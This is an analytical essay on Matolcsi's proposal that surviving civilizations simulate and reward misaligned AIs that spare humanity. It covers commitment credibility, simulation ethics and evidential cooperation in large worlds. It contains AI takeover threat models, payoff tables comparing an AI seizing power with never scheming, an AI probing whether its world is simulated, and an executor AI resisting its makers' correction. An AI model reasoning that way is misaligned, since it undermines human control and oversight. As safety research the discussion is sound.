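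The comparison fits the simulation offer less well. A civilization that kept control of its AIs and still rewarded them would be like a traveller who pays a driver for the lift he would have given her if her car had broken down. This is closer to *Counterfactual Mugging*, where you are asked to act on a bargain about something that didn't happen. Many people who would pay a driver out of gratitude for a real lift might see no reason to give a reward here.

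*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the problem its general form. In the Nobel Prize (2004) committee's account, even a rational, forward-looking government that wants only what is best for its citizens has trouble making believable promises. In an example from the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, the government pledges a tax cut to encourage investment. Once firms have invested, it can withdraw the cut and raise more revenue, so firms that expect this will not invest.

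The same reasoning applies to an AI. Let r be the reward it expects, and B(r) the value to humans of how it behaves when it expects that much. Humans gain

B(r) − r

Before the AI acts, humans should raise the reward r as long as the improvement in the AI's behaviour is worth more to them than the extra reward. Once the AI has acted, B no longer depends on what humans give, so they do best by giving nothing. Suppose the AI's cooperation is worth 1,000 planets to humans, and it will cooperate if it expects ten. If humans can bind themselves to give the reward, they gain 990 planets. If they can't, the AI expects nothing and does not cooperate, although both sides would have preferred the deal. This can happen even if everyone involved is well-meaning and thinks clearly.

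### A child's vow

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi wrote that giving up a tiny share of the universe to save everyone he loves seems obviously worthwhile to him now. He expects to feel differently if he and his friends are still alive in a million years and have to give up ten good planets. He called his commitment "my current self yelling at my future self" to rescue people in other worlds anyway.

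Dai didn't see why the future self would listen. He thought nothing people do today could bind them after a singularity, and the argument for the scheme is much weaker if nobody knows whether they will go through with it. He compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he is ever rich, a vow the adult would just ignore. Another commenter, Ben Pace, had known a few adults who made such commitments to themselves, but he wouldn't believe most people who said they would keep one.

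Matolcsi agreed that he couldn't truly bind himself, but thought the child had promised too much. If the child had solemnly vowed to spend one part in 100 million of his money on action figures, or $10 out of a billion, he would usually keep his word as an adult.

Dai gave two reasons to doubt that later people would keep the promise. An adult today might buy the action figures because he suspects that he owes something to his younger self, but Dai thought future people probably wouldn't believe they owed their past selves anything. They may also value resources differently. For most people now, utility grows roughly with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling adds about the same amount and a billionaire hardly notices the loss of $10. A future utilitarian who values resources linearly would value each additional star as much as the last. One part in 100 million of 10²¹ stars is ten trillion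 stars. If each could support as many people as the Earth does, this person would be giving up the equivalent of ten trillion Earths to save one.

The small size of the share makes no difference to someone who thinks this way. But the promise doesn't depend on everyone's agreement. If people now alive divided 10²¹ stars equally, each would own about 125 billion, and one person could give an AI ten planets billions of times over. Dai's objection defeats the promise only if nearly everyone comes to value resources linearly, or if the majority stops the others from using their share as they like. Matolcsi hopes for a future with enough diversity of thought and freedom of action to prevent both.

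Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, advised Matolcsi to promise only that he would think carefully about the argument after the singularity and carry out the scheme if it still seemed good. He thought acausal trade was too frightening for stronger commitments. This promise would be easy to keep but gives an AI little assurance, because later people would only have to do what they thought best. Matolcsi worried that his future self would think carefully, with nothing at stake, and "decide that he is a total utilitarian after all".

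Matolcsi eventually made a promise somewhere between the two. He promised that if humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know. He will then argue for something like his scheme, and spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it if necessary, unless a serious objection turns up that nobody knows of today. He therefore can't back out just because he is safe by then. But his future self would judge which objections are serious, and if he no longer wanted to pay, he could probably find one.

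Greenblatt thought an advance commitment was useful only to people who care less about saving other universes than their own and who follow evidential decision theory. People who care at least as much about other universes will still want to give the reward later, without a commitment. A causal reasoner sees no point in making a promise to influence what aliens do, and an updateless reasoner will give the reward without having promised. An evidential reasoner may welcome its own promise as a sign that others are promising too, but no longer want to give the reward once it knows that it is safe. Greenblatt suggested a blanket commitment to do whatever the correct decision theory turns out to recommend. This resembles Nelson's second promise from 2007, to act as if he had made whichever promise would have worked best.

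### What could bind later people

A selfish traveller could get his lift if a court would fine him $150 for breaking his promise to pay $100. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* discusses such precommitment devices, which can help people by changing the choices or incentives they will face later. Matolcsi's promise changes neither, so whether he keeps it depends entirely on what kind of person he will be.

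A personal pledge has the advantage that the person who gives the reward is the one who was afraid. But the pledger has to survive, own something worth giving and still care about having promised. Many pledges together are more reliable than one. If 1,000 people each had an independent 1% chance of keeping their word, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. But their chances may not be independent. If there is a 30% chance that all future people decide that giving the reward is a mistake, the chance that anyone gives it can't exceed 70%, however many people sign.

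A law can hold even if no one remembers being afraid. The economist David Henderson suggests seeing the US Constitution, together with independent courts, as a way to make a government's promises credible. According to an article featured in PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, the same rules have very different effects when a ruler can readily revise them than when the ruler can't. But a civilization that has outlived every present state could revise any rule. Some political scientists think a promise is safe as long as one body that can block its repeal wants to keep it. Others think a government keeps a promise only if a majority still wants to when it falls due. In either case, the AI needs human allies when the promise falls due.

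Even a court that sides with the creditor may not make the government pay. US government bonds once promised repayment in gold of a fixed value, and Congress cancelled such promises in 1933. Two years later, in *Perry v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to cancel the government's own promise, but it awarded the bondholder nothing because he hadn't shown a loss.

If the promisers put property in a trust, trustees would control it for the AI's benefit, and later generations would not have to give up anything they thought of as theirs. But nobody can put a distant planet into a trust today. The trust would have to own something that might grow into a claim on planets, such as shares in a leading AI company, and later governments would have to respect that claim. Since AIs can't own property under present law, the trust would also need people to act for them.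 Courts can redirect a charitable trust whose purpose has become impossible or impractical, and later trustees might argue that this had happened if the AI no longer existed.

An aligned AI might make a better executor. People could give it a lasting goal of paying what they had promised, just as many countries have given control of interest rates to central banks that politicians can't instruct. But the AI would have to resist its makers if they changed their minds, and resistance to correction is one of the things safety researchers most want to avoid. If the AI instead did what people wanted, it would stop paying when they wanted it to stop.

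Timing is another difficulty, because people can't trust an AI to keep their promise for them until they solve alignment, and by then much of the danger has passed, along with much of their reason to bind themselves. They would have to appoint the executor soon after solving alignment, while they still remembered being afraid. Matolcsi's scheme similarly requires the AI to bind itself, by rewriting its own code so that it will never harm humans, before it can find out whether doing so will gain it anything.

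People could go further and lock in their values, so that later generations would always care about rescuing worlds like ours. This would remove the motive to break the promise, but it would also preserve any moral mistakes we are making now. They could instead lock in only the obligation to reward the AIs and leave everything else open to change. Later people would then have to give the reward even if they discovered that the promise let other civilizations blackmail them. Shlegeris worried about this sort of danger, and it is also a concern in commitment races.

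### Old debts and bequests

Institutions have sometimes carried out instructions for centuries. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young tradesmen at 5% interest. After 100 years, they were to spend most of the fund and let the rest grow for another 100. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach about £4 million, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. Both funds lasted the full 200 years. By 1990, Boston's held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's more than $2 million.

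The cities did not follow all of Franklin's wishes. For its last 50 years, Philadelphia's fund made mostly home loans, and the city decided to spend its final share on scholarships. Boston used its money to support a technical school. The cities also had a good reason to keep the funds going, because they and their residents benefited from them. The funds are therefore evidence that people can look after money for 200 years, but not that they will then hand it over to an outsider such as an AI.

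Government debt is a closer comparison, because a government that repays gives up money it could have kept. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that new institutions after England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 let the government credibly commit to respecting property rights. The king now needed Parliament's consent to raise and spend money, so he could no longer break contracts with lenders on his own. *1689: Uncovering the World New Institutionalism Created* gives the figures North and Weingast used as evidence. The national debt rose from £1 million in 1688 to £78 million by 1750, yet the interest rate on government bonds fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1739.

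These rates roughly show how much lenders trusted the government. Suppose they would have accepted 3% from a borrower who was certain to pay, and the rest of the 14% reflected their fear of losing everything. They would then have put the chance of default at about 10% each year, and the chance that the government would still be paying after ten years at 36%. On the same assumption, that fear had disappeared by 1739.

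Sussman and Yafeh dispute the history in their own *Constitutions and Commitment*. They show that the extra interest Britain paid for being a risky borrower stayed high, and even rose, in the decades after the revolution. Rates also moved a lot with wars and political instability during much of the eighteenth century. If they are right, lenders were slow to trust a good constitution even though they could watch it working every day, whereas an AI would have to trust institutions that don't exist yet.

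Britain was a reliable debtor in the long run, and in 2015 it paid off bonds whose debts dated back in part to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. But British governments kept needing to borrow, and a default would have made later loans more expensive. Many of their lenders were also wealthy citizens with influence in Parliament. A misaligned AI has no such influence, and a civilization that is no longer in danger doesn't need its help again.

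AI developers have a similar reason to pay deferred rewards at first, because each new AI can find out whether people rewarded earlier ones. That reason disappears once humans no longer need help from misaligned AIs. Simulators never have this reason, because an AI in base reality can't observe whether they paid anyone.

Promises to people with little political power have a worse record. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. It took the land in 1877, after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, including interest. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. The Sioux were able to sue, whereas an AI owed a deferred reward might exist only as a file in storage. Many people might also object to giving anything to a system whose goals conflicted with theirs.

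History also covers a very short time compared with the million years Matolcsi had in mind. If a promise has a constant chance d of being abandoned each year, the chance that it survives T years is about e^(−dT). For a 10% chance of surviving a million years, d can be no more than about 2.3 in a million. No human institution has lasted long enough to show that it could keep the risk that low, although a civilization might become much more stable after solving alignment, or deliver the reward much sooner.

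### How likely payment has to be

An AI doesn't need to be sure of payment. With s as its chance of being in a simulation and k as the chance of payment, a paperclip AI offered ten planets for one spares people if

k > (1 − s) / (10 × s)

If s is 50%, a 10% chance of payment is enough for it to break even. The table also shows the chance needed if the simulators offer 100 planets.

| Chance of being in a simulation | Chance of payment needed for 10 planets | Chance of payment needed for 100 planets |
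|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 30% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 5% | never enough | 19% |

A larger reward can make up for a less credible promise, as long as the AI doesn't find the larger reward harder to believe. One commenter argued that a young AI wouldn't know whether humans would keep their word, so it would put the chance at 50% and still accept. There is no good reason to choose 50%, but if the AI thought it had an even chance of being in a simulation, it could put the chance of humans keeping their word at only 10% and still break even.

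Dai's doubt is mainly about whether later people will run the scheme at all. If they don't, there are no simulations, so this doubt lowers s and not k. Suppose a fraction P of civilizations keep control of their AIs, and a fraction c of those keep the promise by running N simulations and paying ten planets in each. If the AI counts every situation equally, it spares people when

c > (1 − P) / (10 × P × N)

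With P at 10% and N at 1,000, c needs to be only about 0.09%, so the offer would work even if only one successful civilization in 1,000 kept the promise. Each civilization that kept it would have to give away 10,000 planets, which is very little for a civilization that owns 10²¹ stars.

The promise has to be far more credible if sparing people also slows the AI down. Matolcsi estimated that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the universe, and thought people could quite easily set aside one part in ten million for such rewards. Suppose the AI expects to lose the full one part in 100 million, one civilization in ten succeeds, and those that keep the promise give one part in ten million. Then 90% of the successful civilizations have to keep it for the AI to break even. If they give ten times as much, or the delay is only about a month, less than 10% is enough.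 So Dai's doubts hardly matter if the AI gives up only a planet, but they could be decisive if it also has to wait a year and people won't give more than one part in ten million.

### What an AI could learn from a written promise

An AI that has taken over in base reality knows that the people who wrote the promise failed, and that neither they nor their descendants will ever own any galaxies. Their promise is useful to the AI only as evidence about similar people elsewhere who succeeded. Matolcsi hopes the AI will infer that those people made similar promises when they were in danger.

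That inference is reasonable, but the AI also has to judge whether they would keep their promises once they were safe. People who will later pay and people who will later change their minds are both afraid now, so both have a reason to write the same thing. Suppose the AI initially gives a 5% chance that successful civilizations pay. It thinks people in a civilization that will pay have a 90% chance of writing such promises beforehand, and people in one that won't pay have a 60% chance. After reading a promise, it should raise its estimate to

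(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 7.3%

Matolcsi invited others to make similar promises in the comments, or at least to mark that they agreed. Marking agreement takes only a click, so an AI would learn little from it about what people would do with their planets. The AI can also read Dai's replies and see that a thoughtful person expected the promise to fail.

People could provide better evidence by doing something they probably wouldn't do unless they meant to keep the promise. They might put a large sum in trust for AIs, or reward an early AI after it had lost all power to help or harm them. Suppose the chance of their doing this is 30% in a civilization that will keep the promise and 3% in one that won't. An AI that had put the chance of the promise being kept at 5% would raise it to about 34% after seeing this. An AI that had refused when its estimate was 7.3% would now accept,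 given even odds that it was in a simulation whose creators had promised it ten planets.

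## What making the offer would cost

Even if an AI believed and accepted the promise, a civilization that had survived might decide it was wrong to run the simulations. The civilization would have to create worlds in which an AI overthrows human society, and some of those AIs would kill people before the simulators stepped in. If the simulated people are conscious, their fear and pain are as real as anyone's. A thousand simulations of Earth at its current population would put about eight trillion people through a takeover.

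### The people in the simulations

Under Matolcsi's rule, everyone the simulators create, including the simulated people as well as the AI, must end up glad to have existed. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he says he would prefer the simulated people and animals not to be conscious. They could be philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like conscious beings but experience nothing, or characters played by willing actors from outside the simulation. If the AI would notice the difference, he would use conscious people and give them an afterlife so good that even those who had suffered badly would eventually be grateful.

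Nobody knows whether something could behave exactly like a person and feel nothing. If that is impossible, the simulators might create trillions of suffering people while believing they had hurt no one. Using actors to play the people would avoid that risk, but each simulation has billions of parts to fill. Matolcsi admits that some people don't think happiness in an afterlife can make up for every harm, and that it may be hard to make everyone grateful without interfering with their free will.

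When critics say the scheme wastes resources, Matolcsi answers that its supporters can run it using their own share of the universe. That doesn't answer an objection about the people inside the simulations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith generally thinks people should be free to do as they like with what they own, but he argues that nobody may abuse digital minds in their own backyard, just as parents may not abuse their children there.

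An AI that knew the simulators' moral rules might use them to work out that its world was real. For example, if simulators used only zombies, which behave exactly like conscious people but aren't conscious, an AI that could prove the people around it were conscious would know it wasn't in a simulation. But the AI couldn't get this proof from their behavior, and Matolcsi would use conscious people if the AI could tell the difference.

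The AI's own consciousness is a bigger problem, because no actor can play the part of the AI. If simulators refused to create conscious AIs, any AI that knew it was conscious would know that its world was real, and the offer would fail. Matolcsi therefore accepts that some simulated AIs will be conscious and that the simulators will have obligations to them, including those that refuse to cooperate.

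Simulators might be reluctant to create conscious AIs but still create some. Suppose an AI would put its chance of being in a simulation at 90% if it ignored its own consciousness. If only one in ten simulations contains a conscious AI, taking its consciousness into account lowers the odds from 9:1 to 0.9:1, or a chance of about 47%. A paperclip AI would still accept an offer of ten planets for one. If only one simulation in a hundred contains a conscious AI, the chance is about 8%, and it would refuse.

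This assumes that the AI can tell it is conscious. Matolcsi thinks his own consciousness is some evidence that he isn't in the kind of simulation he proposes. One commenter objected that a zombie would be just as convinced that it was conscious, so the conviction is no evidence. If that is right, an AI can't use its own conviction that it is conscious to judge whether it is in a simulation either.

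An AI might also try creating a being that could never be glad to exist, to see whether anyone intervened. Matolcsi says this would count as testing whether the world is real. The simulators would stop the AI before it could create the being, and it might lose even the server they usually give to AIs that refuse.

Simulators could avoid much of the moral problem by predicting what an AI would do without simulating it, as Greenblatt suggested. But a prediction alone wouldn't influence a causal reasoner, and Matolcsi wasn't sure that anyone could accurately predict such a complex mind without creating something that has experiences.

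### Deceiving the AI

Habryka objected to fooling young superintelligences because he thought it would probably lead fully grown ones to retaliate, and was a bad basis for a plan anyway. Matolcsi replied that he was offering AIs deals they would benefit from, not trying to fool them into acting against their own interests. He had taken the word "bamboozle" in his title from a heading in Soares's essay.

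The simulators deceive the AI about its surroundings by showing it stars that aren't there and a history that may never have happened. But they don't have to deceive it about the terms of the deal. An AI that has read Matolcsi's post knows that its world may be staged and what it would earn by sparing people. A shop is similarly open when it tells its staff that it sometimes sends inspectors disguised as customers. The staff, however, chose to work there and can leave, while the AI never agreed to take part.

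Deceiving the simulated AI is hard to justify as self-defence. Carlsmith points out that people may do things to an attacker that would otherwise be wrong, if they are necessary and proportionate. But the simulated AI has never attacked the simulators. It has attacked people in a world the simulators built, and they are deceiving it to protect other people from a different AI.

Matolcsi's rule that the AI must end up satisfied with having been created is a better justification. If the simulators follow it, the AI gets a life it is glad to have and a chance to earn ten planets, and it loses nothing it would have had without them. This is still weaker than consent, because the AI can approve only afterwards.

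Hiding which world the AI is in is easier to defend than tampering with its reasoning so that it underestimates humanity's chances of solving alignment. Someone who only hides the AI's situation can still be making it an offer. But the AI needs to judge humanity's chances to decide whether the deal is worth accepting, so someone who corrupts that judgment is partly choosing its answer and no longer really making it an offer.

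### Planets for people

Carlsmith separates two fears about a misaligned AI. The first is that it will kill people, take their property and overthrow their governments. The second is that its values will shape the future and leave it almost worthless. Matolcsi's offer addresses the first but does almost nothing about the second, because an AI that accepts still keeps nearly everything beyond the Earth.

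A total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible across all worlds, will therefore see little value in the deal. An AI that wants planets will accept only if it gains some on average, so any deal it accepts is an average loss for humans who care only about how many planets they get.

The loss is far larger if humans also have to compensate the AI for a delay. While the AI waits, distant stars move out of everyone's reach. Humans would have to compensate it for all of them and would get only the Earth in return.

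Soares thought even an equal exchange would be a bad deal. He guessed that one big universe holds more than twice as much "Fun" (his word for what makes a future worth having) as two small ones. He said two people in the same room can have more fun than two people in separate rooms.

Planets given to an AI could still have value to a utilitarian. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* notes that, on the standard total utilitarian view, beings matter if they are conscious. An AI might fill its ten planets with conscious beings who enjoy their lives, though a paperclip AI would not. If an AI did this, the loss from the trade would be smaller, but its control of the rest of its universe would also be less of a disaster.

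The deal looks different to someone who fears that an AI will kill their family. Matolcsi describes his moral views as a parliament whose members disagree. The utilitarian members dislike the deal, but others care about his friends and their children, and would gladly give up a tiny share of the universe to save them. Carlsmith similarly criticizes utilitarianism because, in theory, it would have a powerful enough agent replace everyone alive with whatever produced the most pleasure from the same matter. He thinks being nice means giving some weight to what existing beings want, including their wish not to be killed.

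One commenter doubted that any consistent set of values would support what Matolcsi wants. The commenter argued that if you care that some human society continues, one probably will somewhere in a large enough universe, even without a deal. If you care how many there are, it would be better to create more than to use resources to keep one Earth going for a billion years. Matolcsi agreed that this was probably right, but he still thought his common-sense intuitions deserved far more than one part in 100 million of his resources, and he expected every moral theory to turn out somewhat incoherent.

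Recreating the Earth as a reserve in his own universe seemed much easier to Habryka than saving humanity in another, and he wasn't sure he would rather save the other humanity. Recreating the Earth is a good alternative for someone who wants as many people as possible to experience a surviving Earth, but it wouldn't stop an AI from killing the people already in its power.

### The charge of inconsistency

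Soares and Yudkowsky had both warned that AI would very probably kill people's children, so Matolcsi was baffled when Soares suggested that survivors might prefer to spend their planets on something else. Matolcsi wrote that if this was the real objection, Soares and Yudkowsky should tell people that committing a billionth of humanity's future resources could make those deaths much less likely, and that they didn't want to make that commitment. Otherwise, he wrote, they should "stop talking about the children dying if that's just an unimportant afterthought".

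He did not object to utilitarians who never made the emotional appeal. But he thought that anyone who wouldn't spend even one part in 100 million of their resources on saving the children had lost the right to make that appeal. Carl Shulman, who had written with Bostrom about what society owes to digital minds, strongly agreed.

Habryka answered that people could use the same kind of argument to win any dispute. He could, for example, promise to fill his share of the universe with simulations of early Earths where AI improved slowly, and then complain whenever anyone predicted fast improvement. He thought "literally everyone you know dies" gave people a much more accurate picture of a takeover than a warning full of qualifications about other universes.

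Greenblatt replied that Matolcsi's scheme could save lives in base reality, even on the view that there is only one real universe. A real AI might spare people because of Matolcsi's offer, whereas Habryka's imaginary simulations wouldn't change how fast AI improved in the real world.

The charge is fair against someone who expects the scheme to work and appeals to the children's deaths, but still won't pay. It is weaker against Soares, who also had other reasons to think the scheme would fail. A person can care a great deal about a child and still refuse to pay for a treatment they think is useless. Soares said he was often happy to add that aliens might buy copies of people's minds from the AI, but he didn't think he had to say so every time.

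### Paying AIs that seize power

Forethought wants to pay AIs for their service so that a misaligned AI has something to lose by rebelling. The simulation offer rewards AIs that have already rebelled, which might encourage others to try. To prevent this, Matolcsi requires that an AI that chose not to scheme do at least as well as one that seized power and gave it up.

Suppose an AI wants only to survive and has not yet tried to take over. It thinks it is equally likely to be in a simulation or in base reality, and that a takeover attempt would have a 60% chance of success in either. If the attempt fails, humans will delete the AI. If the attempt succeeds and the AI hands over power, assume the AI is sure to survive in base reality. Its developers there have also promised to revive it one day if it never schemes, and it thinks there is a 70% chance they will. The table shows its overall chance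 of survival.

| What the AI does | Simulators reward nobody | Simulators reward only AIs that seized power and gave it up | Simulators also reward AIs that never schemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizes power, then hands it over | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Never schemes | 35% | 35% | 85% |

If simulators reward nobody, the AI does slightly better by never scheming. Rewarding only AIs that seized power gives the AI a strong reason to attempt a takeover, and Matolcsi's extra rule removes that reason.

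But the rule covers only simulated AIs. Without the developers' promise, the AI in the last column would have only a 50% chance of survival if it never schemed, so it would attempt a takeover. The rule alone would prevent this only if the AI put its chance of being in a simulation above 60%. The repair therefore works much better if real developers also offer a deferred reward. Matolcsi supports this, and thinks humans should reward the AIs that work for them with planets or even percentages of the universe.

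Neither the problem nor the repair makes much difference to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. With the same probabilities, an attempted takeover is worth about 3 × 10²⁰ planets to that AI because it might win the real universe, so an extra ten planets, whether for seizing power or for restraint, won't change its decision.

The simulators also have to distinguish an AI that chose not to scheme from one that never saw a good opportunity. They could rerun the AI with a better opportunity, but that would put more simulated people at risk.

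### Complacency

People who hear that an AI might spare them may put less effort into preventing a takeover. Matolcsi warned against this in his post. He stressed that many people might still die during the takeover, and he called losing everything beyond the Earth a huge tragedy for anyone who values what humanity could do with it. But he thought his argument was a strong case against claiming a more than 80% chance that AI will kill literally everyone, and he wanted people either to stop claiming this or to explain where he was wrong.

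Habryka feared that such arguments would mislead people who had not yet understood how bad a takeover would be. He especially disliked telling them that the AI would leave them alone. He expected the AI to take the universe apart and leave humans with no power over what happened to them, even if it traded with survivors elsewhere.

Habryka also defended Soares's essay, which had refuted several weak arguments for survival but left out Matolcsi's. He thought refuting the weak arguments was more important than discussing Matolcsi's better one, because people were using the weak ones to influence what others did now. Greenblatt replied that writers who refute a bad argument should also mention any better one that sounds similar, and that Soares had not. Habryka agreed that a section on the better argument would have improved the essay, but he thought its main argument was still sound. Greenblatt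 suggested telling the public that a takeover would end humanity's control over its future and would probably kill billions, a warning that is true whether or not an AI would spare the survivors.

None of them offered evidence about how readers respond. Whether the harm from complacency would outweigh the offer's benefit depends on what a person is trying to protect. Suppose the risk of takeover is 30% and the chance that a takeover kills everyone is 60%, so the risk of everyone dying is 18%. If publishing the offer lowers the 60% to 50%, that risk falls to 15%. Complacency would have to raise the risk of takeover from 30% to 36% to cancel the benefit. But for someone who cares almost entirely about humanity's control of the distant future, the offer has hardly any benefit, so even a small increase in the risk of takeover would make publishing it a mistake.

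## How civilizations that never meet could share norms

Matolcsi's offer depends on what the descendants of people like us would want from an AI. An AI might also ask how the many unknown civilizations in a large universe would want it to behave. It could have a reason to act on the answer even if none of them ever simulated it or knew it existed.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, set out the argument. Most writers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

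### Cooperating with those who think alike

Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each reply C or D without consulting the others. Replying C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and replying D gives the sender $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by replying D. But each player gets $38 if everyone replies C and only $5 if everyone replies D.

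If the other players were exact copies of you, they would reply as you did, so you would be choosing between $38 and $5. Even if they aren't copies, replying C is worthwhile if it is evidence that each of the others is at least 14 percentage points more likely to reply C. Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality. He compared it to two children dividing 507 by 13 and getting the same answer without influencing each other.

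On Earth, people usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choice. Oesterheld therefore applies the idea to places nobody can observe. His argument has four steps:

1. The universe contains many civilizations that reason about such problems much as we do but are too far away to contact.
2. Many of them have different goals from ours and care about what happens in places they can't reach.
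3. If we give their goals some weight here, that is evidence that they give our goals some weight there.
4. Helping someone else's goals often costs little, so each civilization does better by acting on a compromise between everyone's goals than by pursuing only its own.

Similar reasoning is enough for civilizations that never meet to share norms, whereas acausal trade requires each party to predict a particular partner. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) thinks humans might be able to cooperate through similar reasoning, but that acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AIs.

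### An example with two civilizations

Suppose one civilization wants less suffering and another wants more art, and both care about the two worlds equally. Each has 100 units of resources, and spending *r* units on a goal in one world produces √*r* units of value. If each spends everything on its own goal, each gets √100 = 10. If each splits its resources equally between the two goals, each gets √50 ≈ 7.07 from its own world and the same from the other, for a total of 14.1, which is 41% more.

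The first civilization can't see what the second does. By dividing its resources, it gives up 10 − 7.07 = 2.93 at home, and it gains 7.07 if the other does the same. It should therefore divide them only if doing so makes the other more likely to do the same by at least 2.93 / 7.07, or about 41 percentage points, which is a lot to expect between civilizations that never meet.

A much weaker link is enough if there are many civilizations. Suppose there are 1,000 others of each kind, and our decision to divide our resources makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do so. We should then expect ten more art-lovers to help us, a gain of 70.7, and ten more civilizations with our own goal to spend less on it, a loss of 29.3. Subtracting the 2.93 we give up ourselves leaves a net gain of about 38.

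The gain depends on how common each kind of civilization thinks its own goal is. Treutlein shows, in a model with the same square-root returns, that the gain shrinks quickly if each kind thinks most others share its goal. The table uses his formulas.

| Share of others that each kind thinks have its own goal | Resources each gives to the other goal | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
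| 75% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 100% | none | none |

The loss comes mostly from disagreement about which goals are common. If both kinds of civilization agree that three-quarters have the first goal, Treutlein's compromise still gives the first kind about 23% more than it would get alone, and the second about 56% more. Gains also shrink more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources.

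Civilizations must also settle on the same compromise. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Utilities have no common unit, though. Multiplying all of a civilization's utilities by 100 leaves its preferences unchanged but gives it 100 times the influence on the sum. Treutlein warns that some ways of putting utilities on a common scale would leave certain civilizations worse off than they would be without cooperation. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains from cooperating, partly because others might independently choose it too.

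### Four premises and their weak points

The universe has to be large enough to contain many similar reasoners. It probably extends far beyond what we can observe and may be infinite. But if infinitely many civilizations already help us, more help may not increase the total. Treutlein assumes a finite number of civilizations and thinks a good theory of ethics for infinite worlds would probably not change his conclusions. He is less sure what happens if there are almost as many different goals as civilizations. Each civilization might then be more like the two in the example, which needed a strong link between their choices.

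The civilizations' choices must also be correlated. If our choices were correlated only with those of near-copies of ourselves, we would have nothing to trade, because we would share the same goals. Oesterheld argues that the correlation could extend to those with different goals, since people can agree about decision theory and still want very different things, as Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik do.

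Treutlein raises a harder problem. To know what we can infer from our choice about a slightly different mind, we have to work out how that mind would choose. But that mind is trying to work out the same thing about us, so we can't settle the evidence before we decide. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's report, said this problem was connected to his doubts that the idea has practical implications for humans.

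A causal reasoner will reject the third premise, that evidence about distant choices is a reason to act. Even an evidential reasoner may stop cooperating once it has better evidence about what others will do. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will choose D (defect). You can then learn almost nothing more about their replies from your own, so you should choose D too. Most of the others defect because the postal worker tells them something similar. An updateless player would ignore the news and cooperate. A superintelligence that learned to predict distant civilizations accurately might likewise stop cooperating with them unless it was updateless.

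Finally, we need some idea of what the other civilizations want. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. A mind that shared all of them except our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. If alien values are equally fragile, our attempts to help could be worthless. Oesterheld answers that we don't have to help any particular species. If the values of evolved beings lie close together, help that doesn't suit one species will benefit another. But if they form small, widely separated clusters, it may benefit nobody, and no one knows which is true.

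Some pairs of goals also leave nothing to gain from cooperation. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with 100 tons of steel. Every ton that one ruler uses for the other's goal is a ton lost to their own. A paperclip AI might still gain by sparing the Earth if civilizations elsewhere value the people on it far more than the AI values the planet's material.

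### Critch's case for simple norms

Oesterheld's compromise would be very hard to calculate. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks civilizations are more likely to agree on a few simple norms. His *Acausal normalcy* (2023) criticizes the usual story, in which two civilizations reach a bargain by simulating each other, including each other's simulations of them, and so on. He thinks they could reach a bargain with far less computation by writing arguments about each other.

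One tool for this is Payor's Lemma, a result in the logic of proofs. Let *x* be the statement that civilizations keep some norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. The lemma concerns civilizations that will keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. In symbols, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. If that much is provable, so is *x*:

1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well, by ordinary logic.
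2. A proof of *x* can therefore be extended into a proof of □*x* → *x*, so □*x* implies □(□*x* → *x*).
3. By assumption, □(□*x* → *x*) implies *x*. Combining this with step 2 gives □*x* → *x*.
4. Step 3 is itself a proof of □*x* → *x*, so □(□*x* → *x*) is true.
5. By the same assumption, *x* follows.

The reasoning ends after a few lines and requires no simulations. But the lemma assumes that civilizations already have this policy, without showing that they would adopt it.

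Critch also thinks one-to-one trades are inefficient. A civilization could instead do things that many others would value and help decide what they all tolerate, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. He expects the most widely shared norms to be about respecting boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side. Asking before entering someone's home is such a norm, unlike copying this season's fashions. Because living things depend on boundaries, many kinds of mind could discover these norms independently and expect others to have discovered them too.

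On a cosmic scale, this would mean that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and that civilizations that can never reach us should get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves or their ideas.

Dai asked why civilizations would settle on norms instead of merging all their goals into one utility function, much like Oesterheld's weighted sum. Critch replied that merging requires boundaries too. Civilizations would have to decide whether to add or multiply their utilities, and how to stop anyone from exaggerating its preferences to gain influence. That is a good reason to expect some rules, but not necessarily rules that leave weaker parties alone. Dai also pointed out that many members of this society might be misaligned AIs. Another commenter expected the most aggressively expanding civilizations to have the most influence, because they would control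 the most resources. Such civilizations might agree to respect only one another's borders.

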